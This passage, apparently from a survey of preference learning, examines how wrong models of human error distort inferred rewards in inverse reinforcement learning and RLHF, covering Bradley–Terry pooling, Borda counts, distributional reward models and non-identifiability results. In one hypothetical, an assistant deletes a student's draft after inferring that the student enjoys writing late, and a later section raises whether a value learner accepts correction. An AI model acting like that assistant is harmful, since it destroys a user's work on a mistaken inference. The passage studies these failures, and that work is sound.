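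They also prove that a larger set makes such a learner more confident, since each added option can only rule out more rewards. Freedman and colleagues report the reverse, with overconfidence in A1 and underconfidence in A2. Their learner allows for noisy choices, so either direction is possible. But adding the 100-gram pack in the example above made the learner more confident, and the negative regret in A2 also suggests the extra options strengthened correct beliefs. A reversed sign in the entropy figures, which measure confidence, would explain the disagreement.

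A learner needs to know something about the person to follow either piece of advice. A large set is safe only if the person overlooked nothing better than what they chose. What counts as better depends on the reward being inferred, so the learner can't tell an A2 error from a B2 error in advance. For a small set, the learner only needs to identify a few options that the person definitely had, which depends on what they saw or could do. The set doesn't have to be complete. Under the Boltzmann formula, a shopper who wants more peanuts buys the 200-gram pack 2.7 times as often as the 100-gram one, whatever else they saw. A learner that looks only at purchases of those two packs can therefore infer the right preference.

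People can take a long time to reveal their other options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone with β = 5 has two options, one better than the other by 1, the chance that they show the worse one even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their algorithm therefore generates alternatives by altering the demonstration. It adds small random errors and works out what would have happened if the person had used the joystick less or changed its direction less often. This assumes that someone who can do a task carefully could also have done it carelessly.

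Jonnavittula and Losey tested the algorithm with ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. In one, the arm tilted the coffee cup whenever it moved across the table. The algorithm estimated the reward more accurately than a learner that assumed the students could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred the resulting behaviour. But the researchers had designed all three tasks so that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted. The study is a fair test of the method for people with limited control, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the method loses with people who can do exactly what they intend.

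### Evidence from purchases

Economists have looked for the same problem in real choices. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, studied 111,890 American households that bought car insurance with one of five deductibles (the amount a customer pays towards a claim). On average, a $250 deductible cost $65 a year more than a $500 one but, with an average claim probability of 8.8%, reduced expected payments by only about $22 a year. Choosing the $250 deductible would suggest strong risk aversion in a household that had considered the $500 one, but not necessarily in one that hadn't.

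Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles. Even a household that missed two would choose one of its three favourites, so its choice rules out any preferences that would rank the chosen deductible fourth or fifth. This usually leaves an informative range of possible preferences. They find that low risk aversion can explain the data, and that the choices of more than three in four households can be explained only if they did not consider every deductible. That share depends on the assumption that households maximise expected utility, so some of them may have considered every deductible and chosen in another way.

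The assumed options can also change which product appears most popular. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the market share each brand would have if every customer considered all five brands. In one market, brand O comes fourth, with 17%, if the method treats the customers' options as known, but first, with 50%, if it allows for options that the researcher can't observe. Nobody knows the true preferences, so the comparison shows only how much the estimates depend on the assumption.

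A learner has to assume something about what people notice. Otherwise, as *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out, attention alone can explain any pattern of choices. A shopper who buys one pack on 70% of visits and another on 30% may have noticed only the first on 70% of visits and only the second on the rest, in which case we can't tell from the purchases what they like. The paper therefore restricts how attention can work, and in its simulations this is enough to reject many incorrect preference orderings even with limited data.

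## Comparisons pooled from people who want different things

Developers of language models infer one reward from the choices of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. A reward model, usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text, gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores to maximise

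Σ ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

over all recorded comparisons, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. This is maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, usually with β = 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula "a useful approximation of human preferences".

The reward model's score depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the judge. If 60% of choices favour answer A over answer B, the best fit gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It gives the same lead whether 60% of judges firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or every judge slightly prefers A and picks B by mistake 40% of the time. The model therefore treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's choices.

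### A minority with more at stake

Suppose 60% of judges prefer A by 1 unit, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. The fit puts A ahead by 0.41, but on average B is worth 3.4 units more than A, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The fit would not change with more data, or if the minority preferred B by 1,000 units.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developer asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading but may cost poorer students a great deal.

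The fit can do better if the judges make mistakes. Suppose that each judge in the first example follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Judges in the majority now pick A only 73% of the time, because they don't care much, while those in the minority almost always pick B. A wins 44% of the comparisons, and the fit correctly puts B ahead by 0.25. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the damage from pooling as the best achievable average value divided by the trained model's average value. It finds that the limits on this ratio are much lower if people choose probabilistically than if they always pick their favourite.

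Mistakes don't always let a minority's strong preference outweigh the majority's weak one, though. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit. Even with Boltzmann mistakes, this option wins at least 0.7 × 0.73 ≈ 51% of comparisons, however strongly the other 30% prefer the alternative. The fit therefore favors the majority's option, and the average loss from following it has no upper limit.

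### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judges' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a judge's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that under hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another answer chosen at random. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on every ballot.

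The proof starts from the best fit, where each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its observed number, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so it has more predicted wins. The scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as their observed win rates.

In another of the paper's examples, this order differs from the order of average values. The judges fall into three groups, and each judge picks the answer they value more.

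| Answer | Value to 60% of judges | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 1.03 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 0 |

X has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. It still comes second because Y beats Z so often. So the failure isn't limited to cases where a majority outvotes a minority with more at stake.

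The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and comparisons that include every pair equally often. The last condition matters in this example because the fit puts X first if judges compare X with Y more than one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. Developers often generate the answers with a language model, so common answers appear in more comparisons than rare ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case of this kind with four answers in two groups. The average log odds in the judges' choices favour the first group, but the fitted rewards are higher on average for the second.

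Pooling can also produce cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles as one way human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one third of judges rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Every judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. The fitted model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

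### Whether average value is the right standard

Aouad and colleagues aim to maximise average value, a standard they justify with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. They object that the Borda count is less intuitive and has no comparably strong justification. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious. They show that the Borda count equals the average percentile at which judges place an answer among all the answers, so a judge can't gain influence by caring more. This hurts the students who need the grant, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

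Averaging value across judges also requires a common unit, which their rankings don't provide. How often judges make mistakes provides one only if they all have the same β, because choices reveal only the product of β and value.

Even if average value is the right standard, comparisons may not contain enough information to rank answers by it. Suppose judges split evenly between answers A and B. Those who choose B might prefer it by 3 while the others prefer A by 1, or they might prefer B by 1 while the others prefer A by 3. B is better on average in the first case and worse in the second, but judges who never make mistakes produce the same data in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

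The two orders agree if judges' deviations from the average value are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution. The 60/40 example violates this condition. The average gap is 3.4 in favour of B, but the majority's gap is 4.4 below that average and the minority's is 6.6 above it.

Another weakness of the Borda count is that judges can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three groups, Y beats X because X's supporters honestly say that they prefer Y to Z. If one in five of them claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y would win only 59% of its comparisons and X would come first. Averaging the values that judges report would instead let anyone gain influence by exaggerating.

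A developer could apply another voting rule, such as Copeland's, to the same data. Copeland's rule ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote, and it would put X first. Choosing between these rules is partly an ethical decision, and a developer who fits a standard reward model makes that decision, perhaps without noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also argues that the pooled score reflects an aggregation rule and isn't a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

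### What happens to strong preferences

Aouad and colleagues explain more directly how the fit discounts strong preferences. They describe answers by features and give each judge a weight on every feature. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the inferred weights are proportional to a weighted average of the judges' own weights, in which judges with less predictable choices count for more.

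With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, a judge with a weight of 1 contributes 0.21 to this average and a judge with a weight of 10 contributes 0.39. Caring ten times as much therefore gives a judge only 1.9 times the influence, and caring a hundred times as much adds almost nothing more. (The paper claims that the contribution falls to zero as preferences grow stronger, but under its own assumption of normal differences the contribution levels off at 0.40.)

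Their alternative, the sign estimator, looks for scores that correctly predict as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how confident the predictions are. They prove that it recovers the order of average values if the judges' disagreement is symmetric around the average. In tests on simulated personas modelled on real users, which didn't assume symmetry, the inferred reward disagreed with the population average on 8% of preferences, compared with 12% for the standard fit. But the estimator would still choose A in the 60/40 example, where the disagreement isn't symmetric.

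Comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees cause a different problem. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that near-certain preferences can make a model's other predictions extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. Under their formula for the Bradley–Terry model, if the two preference probabilities that determine a third are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a small change in one of them changes the third by more than twice as much in about 7% of cases, and by more than ten times as much in about 0.3%.

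They conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or deliberately weaken strong preferences. In their view, the sensitivity may be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow field, while a general-purpose model may need weaker preferences. They also recommend asking judges to rank three or more answers, because this makes the sensitive region smaller. But their proof compares the probabilities of whole rankings with those of single choices, and their experiments used only pairs, so it is unclear how much more robust a trained model would be.

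Rankings have a clearer advantage when judges disagree. If two judges rank three answers in exactly opposite orders, each pair of answers gets one vote each way, whatever the orders are. So we can't tell what the two judges want from pairwise data, but we could from a full ranking by each. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a more general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of judge in a population.

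### Estimating a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version of their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted probability that answer a beats answer b is

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads each answer's probability over ten possible values. A wide distribution is a warning that judges disagree about an answer or are judging it by different standards.

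In a simulation, options are numbered from 0 to 1. Every option below 0.8 is worth its own number. Each of the others is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a coin toss that the learner can't see. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average but wins only half of its comparisons, while option 0.7 wins 80%. The standard fit followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts, and DPL correctly assigned wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

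The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. For half of it, judges had picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models based on the language model Llama-2-7B. They tested these on 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

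| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with means and deviations | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL with ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
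| The same, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL detected the mixture of standards. In the version with means and deviations, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in value for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the combined data. Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their distributions under DPL, which penalises any answer that some judges might strongly dislike, made the reward model safer, but ranking them by their average value did not.

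The experiment makes the problem look worse than it was in the original data. There, the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke harmful answers, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues made this impossible by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

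DPL also cannot recover how much people care when the comparisons don't contain that information. In the 60/40 example, it must make Φ equal to 0.6, so it still gives A the higher mean.

### When the comparison measures something else

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the hidden context is a fact about the world. A language model predicts what will happen when a robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle. A simulated judge then picks whichever of two possible outcomes is closer to what actually happened.

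In a simpler case, a cube ends up on the left 50% of the time and on the right 50% of the time, but never in the middle. When it ends up on the right, "middle" beats "left" because it is closer to the true position, so "middle" wins half of the comparisons between the two. By the same reasoning, every outcome wins half of its comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit then gives each outcome a probability of one third, even though the cube never ends up in the middle.

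Shi and colleagues began with a model whose estimates of accident risk were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. After Bradley–Terry training, it gave 33% to 43% of its probability to outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated variations of the same push. More comparisons didn't help, because the best possible Bradley–Terry fit has the same flaw. Training the model on the same comparisons with a likelihood based on the judge's actual rule kept that share at or below 1.4%.

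The fitted order also differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 situations, because most training pairs came from the model's own predictions and some pairs therefore appeared more often than others. With a fixed limit on acceptable risk, the distorted model rejected too many safe pushes. Adjusting the limit corrected this but required the true probabilities, which the comparisons were meant to replace.

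The study used one small model and no human judges, so it doesn't show how far real reward models are off.

### Giving doubtful judgments less weight

Some judges disagree because they are mistaken. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for this by setting β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the judge's choice, and then

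β = σ( k × (θ − D) ),

where θ is the value of D at which β is one half and k sets how sharply β falls around it. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little effect on the reward.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases: BRU, which has 205 questions, and CogBias, which has about 29,000. One such bias is the conjunction fallacy, in which people think that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and, without having people judge the answers, marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

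Language models trained with this method answered correctly 67.6% of the time on CogBias and 49.2% on BRU. Models trained with a fixed β scored about 2% and 10% at each of the four values tested. Before either kind of training, the model scored 42.4% on CogBias.

Every fixed β fails because it sets only the scale of the inferred rewards, so the biased answer, which wins three in four choices, always comes out ahead. If β differs between the two kinds of choice, the correct answer comes out ahead whenever the β for choices favoring it is more than three times the β for choices favoring the biased answer. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct answer's inferred reward is higher by about 1.7.

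These two values of β don't describe a real decision-maker, however, because β depends on which answer the judge chose. At a lead of 1.7, the formula gives an 82% probability of choosing the correct answer and a 46% probability of choosing the biased one, which add up to more than 100%. The method is easier to understand as using the language model as a second judge to help decide which human choices to trust.

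The results also depend heavily on that second judge. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was systematically wrong. After this correction, it identified the more biased answer in 82% of CogBias pairs. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model for the 21 biases the judge recognised at least 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it barely recognised.

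Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have documented in long-running experiments. This defence doesn't extend to the 60/40 example, where both groups choose exactly what they want. A second judge that wrongly treated the minority's preference as a bias would give that preference even less weight.

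## Learning the person's errors together with the person's goals

If a wrong behavioural model distorts the inferred reward, one remedy is to learn the model from the person's behaviour along with the reward, instead of fixing it in advance. This is hard because different combinations of goals and errors can explain the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes they could quit. A learner that sees only the smoking could conclude that this person likes cigarettes and is good at getting what they like, or that they want to quit and keep failing. The first conclusion suggests helping them get cigarettes, and the second suggests helping them quit.

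### One policy, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their errors. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, their term for the behavioural model. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner already knows π in every state, so more data couldn't help.

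Their first theorem states that every reward function can explain every policy π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

Suppose a commuter always goes to the café instead of taking the train, because they plan well and value the café route at 5.6 and the train at 5. The first row of the table describes this commuter correctly, and the other rows predict exactly the same behaviour.

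| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | 5.6 for the café route, 5 for the train |
| Goes to the café whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the worst route | −5.6 for the café route, −5 for the train |

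The last row reverses the commuter's preferences, and the same reversal works for any person. Let −p be the planner that gives each reward the policy p would give its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Someone who always defeated their own aims would therefore look just like someone who perfectly pursued the opposite aims.

Observing the person in more environments helps when the behavioural model is right, but it can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), because both pairs imply the same behaviour in every environment.

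Choosing a cautious policy doesn't remove the risk either. For any policy, the regrets under R and −R add up to the difference between the highest and lowest total rewards possible under R, so at least one regret is at least half that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann reach the same bound through a theorem by Everitt and colleagues.

### Whether simplicity picks out the truth

When too many hypotheses fit the data, the usual answer is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They argue that this doesn't help:

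1. Any pair that explains the policy also gives a short way to compute it, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A few instructions turn a program for the policy into one of the degenerate pairs, for example "follow this policy and ignore the reward".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair that fits.
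4. The reversed pair needs only two minus signs more than the true one, so it is about as simple.

Program length depends on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language that abbreviated the true pair to a single symbol and made every other pair very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which the operations above are short. This requirement seems fair, because a language built around the true pair would already contain the answer.

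The "small constant" is a bigger problem. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy has a million bits, and converting a policy into a pair, or a pair into a policy, takes 100 bits. The simplest pair then has at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pair that ignores the reward has at most 1,000,100. This gap of up to 200 bits is small relative to a million, but a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so 200 bits change the weight by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. If the true pair were the simplest, the prior could still give it overwhelmingly more weight than the degenerate one.

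The argument therefore also works only if the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with mostly qualitative arguments. One is that a true account of a person has to specify the exact size of every bias. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, so choosing one account adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. They also point out that nobody has found a simple rule for getting from behaviour to preferences, despite a very long search.

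The conjecture is plausible, but none of this proves it. A program for the policy also has to include, in some form, any bias that affects behaviour. And if a thousand accounts of a person are all reasonable, specifying one of them takes about ten extra bits, but the learner doesn't have to choose one, and the combined weight of all thousand makes up for the weight each one loses. The degenerate pairs also come in many variants, though, so this doesn't show that the reasonable accounts get more weight overall.

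The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the reversed pair's two minus signs add ten bits to its description, the prior favours the true pair by about 1,000 to 1, but another reasonable language could make the reversed pair shorter. Control engineers routinely describe behaviour as minimising a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign changed, and neither description is simpler. The designer of a learner that will maximise whatever it infers therefore has to specify whether higher numbers mean better or worse outcomes.

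Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude those pairs, but not a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

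Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might help separate their goals from their errors. In one example from the literature, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. These rewards are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect it to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided that the variables meant what their names suggest. For a human brain, working out what the internal "variables" mean is itself a hard problem.

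### Learning the planner from many tasks

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones would be enough for a learner to make such judgments too.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on simulated people. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because a person who minimises −R could do so in every task, so they add one of two further assumptions:

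- The learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. If it knows that someone wants to reach a certain square, and they walk towards it, they can't be minimising their reward.
- The person is close to optimal, which excludes planners that seek the worst outcome.

The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Gradient descent can adjust the network to fit behaviour with known rewards, or adjust the rewards to fit behaviour while the network stays fixed. Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. When none of the policies came with known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

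The tasks were gridworlds of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward. There were six kinds of simulated people (one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident) and a version of each with Boltzmann noise. The score is the true reward from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages of the scores in the paper:

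| Planner the learner used | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
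| Exact planner for an optimal person | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner from known rewards beat assuming Boltzmann noise by about ten percentage points, and learning it from a near-optimal start beat that assumption by about seven. However, the near-optimal start gained only one point on people with noise. For people whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, assuming Boltzmann noise worked practically as well as either learning method.

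Despite these averages, Shah and colleagues say that the benefit of learning is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network in place of an exact planner. For an optimal person, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network trained with known rewards scored 86.9%. But the exact planner did badly with most of the noisy people, and real people are noisy. The study didn't test an exact planner that allows for the right amount of noise, so it doesn't show whether learning the planner beats a good conventional model. Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to reduce the loss from using a network.

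The network trained from scratch, without known rewards or a near-optimal start, inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 62% to 64% for the two other learned networks. The exact planner inferred the best reward for that person but predicted only 26% of their actions. (Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all of these figures.) So when a learner infers both the planner and the reward, accurate predictions, even in new environments, are very weak evidence that the reward is right.

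Both added assumptions have limits. Assuming that the person is near-optimal rules out the reversed commuter, but not the one who gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, because that commuter is perfectly optimal. Shah and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting rewards depend only on location. Assuming that some rewards are known is more informative, but it requires knowing what the person wants. An experimenter who pays a volunteer to reach a square must still assume that the volunteer wants the money. Even if they do, they may make different mistakes when pursuing their own goals, since Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

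### Modelling particular biases

Evans and colleagues allow for fewer kinds of error. They specify a few biases and use Bayesian inference to work out which ones a person has, along with what the person likes and believes. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, with the same weights of 1/(1 + kt) as in the gym example. A "naive" person doesn't foresee that discounting will change their mind later, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a detour to avoid temptation.

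Suppose Alice is two steps from a doughnut shop. In the other direction, a second branch is three steps away and a vegetarian café is five steps away. A doughnut gives her a reward of 6 immediately and −2 a step later, and the café gives her 12 a step after she arrives. With k = 1, she initially values the nearer branch at 6/3 − 2/4 = 1.5 and the café at 12/7 ≈ 1.7, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, a doughnut is worth 6 − 2/2 = 5 to her and the café only 12/4 = 3, so she goes in.

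A learner that assumes optimality would infer that Alice prefers doughnuts, but that doesn't explain why she didn't go to the nearer branch. A learner that allows for naive discounting can infer that she values the café more, but not enough to resist the doughnuts. Other explanations also fit. She may not have known that the nearer branch was open, or she may like the farther one better. Evans and colleagues showed 31 people a similar route without telling them anything about the person's preferences or knowledge. The participants gave those two explanations more often than temptation, and the researchers' model also rated them higher.

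In another test, the person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that they preferred the café, and 27 of 50 human judges (54%) agreed. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred the opposite. The match with the judges is weak support because they were almost evenly split. The paper gives a 95% interval of ±7 points, but for 50 independent answers that is only one standard error. Human judges may also share the same mistakes, and Evans and colleagues call for an alternative to using human judgment as the standard.

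Chan and colleagues found that modelling a bias correctly can even make rewards easier to infer. But inference can go wrong when the person has a bias that the learner doesn't consider. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

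### Inferring a set of rewards

A learner can also avoid modelling the mistakes and assume only a limit on how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function that is consistent with such limits. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a number εₖ, and a reward R stays in the set only if

(best J under R) − (J of demonstrator k under R) ≤ εₖ.

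Here J is scaled to be an average reward per step, and rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. The conditions are linear in R, so a standard linear program can search the set. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and the true reward stays in it as long as no declared limit is too low. The earlier *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) also used known limits on people's losses but required one demonstrator to be optimal.

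This approach can succeed where a noise model fails. Suppose option A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. One careful person picks A 90% of the time, and nine careless people always pick B. The declared limits are 0.1 for the careful person and 1 for the others. Because 91% of the choices are B, a Boltzmann learner infers that B is better. Assuming a lower β for the careless people doesn't solve the problem, because enough of them would still outweigh the careful one. For any positive β, the model predicts that people pick the better option more than half the time, so it can't represent someone who is consistently wrong.

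Under the set approach, the careless people's choices rule out no rewards, since these people may lose everything. If B were better by g, the careful person would lose 0.9g. That loss can't exceed 0.1, so g is at most 0.11. The set therefore runs from "A is better by 1" to "B is better by 0.11".

Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can be accurate even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, provided the demonstrators' skills cover enough of the task. But the proof requires the declared limits to be close to the demonstrators' actual losses, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the limits are loose.

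The test used gridworlds with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. The method's error fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20, while a maximum entropy learner's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Error here means how far the truly best policy falls short of the best possible score under the inferred reward. This measure is lenient because a reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of 0.

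A second experiment avoids this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five tools. The inferred scores ranked the correct answer above a slightly wrong one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A constant score would have got 50%.

The constant reward is also the main weakness of the approach. If every outcome is equally good, nobody loses anything, so no declared limit can exclude that reward. The limits alone therefore can't establish that a person prefers one thing to another. Kim and colleagues address this by picking the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over some policy assumed to be much worse. Another solution is to specify a minimum amount by which one demonstrator outperforms another. If the learner knows that the careful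 person outperforms the careless ones by at least 0.5, then A must be better than B by at least 0.56. Both solutions require another assumption about who is doing well, which the learner can't infer from the choices.

The no-regret assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied involves a similar sacrifice, because an observer can learn which action is best but not by how much.

Looser limits allow more rewards into the set, which makes it less informative. With a limit of 0.1 for the careful person, a learner that picks A risks losing 0.11 and one that picks B risks losing 1, so A is clearly safer. With a limit of 0.5, picking A risks losing 0.56. With a limit of 0.9, every reward is possible and both options risk losing 1. The set also has no probabilities, so the learner can't tell how likely a reward that favours B is.

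Limits that are too tight exclude the true reward. If the careful person's limit were 0.05, the set would contain no reward under which A is better by more than 0.5. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. That works for arithmetic, where the correct answers are known, but measuring performance on human preferences would require already knowing what people want.

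## What a value learner does with a wrong inference

An error in an inferred reward starts to matter when a machine acts on that reward. A value learner is a system that infers what people want and acts on the inference. It looks for the actions with the highest inferred reward, and it may also have to decide whether to accept a correction from the person. A wrong model of the person's behaviour can affect both decisions.

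### How optimising enlarges the error

The renter from an earlier example valued quiet and light equally, at 1 per unit, but random answers and a badly chosen set of comparisons led the learner to infer weights of 0.977 and 0.729. Suppose the learner has a budget of 10 to improve the renter's flat, where a unit of quiet costs 1 and a unit of light costs 0.8. Spending everything on light would be worth 12.5 to the renter. The learner calculates that each unit of money buys 0.977 of reward as quiet and only 0.911 as light, so it spends everything on quiet, which is worth 10. The renter gets a fifth less than was possible, and the absolute loss grows in proportion to the budget even though the inference error stays the same.

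The learner would have done better for the renter if it had optimized the inferred reward less fully. If it had increased quiet and light in proportion to their inferred weights until the money ran out, it would have bought 6.3 units of quiet and 4.7 of light, for a true reward of 10.9. Moving the money spent on light into quiet raises the inferred reward from 9.5 to 9.8 but lowers the true reward from 10.9 to 10.

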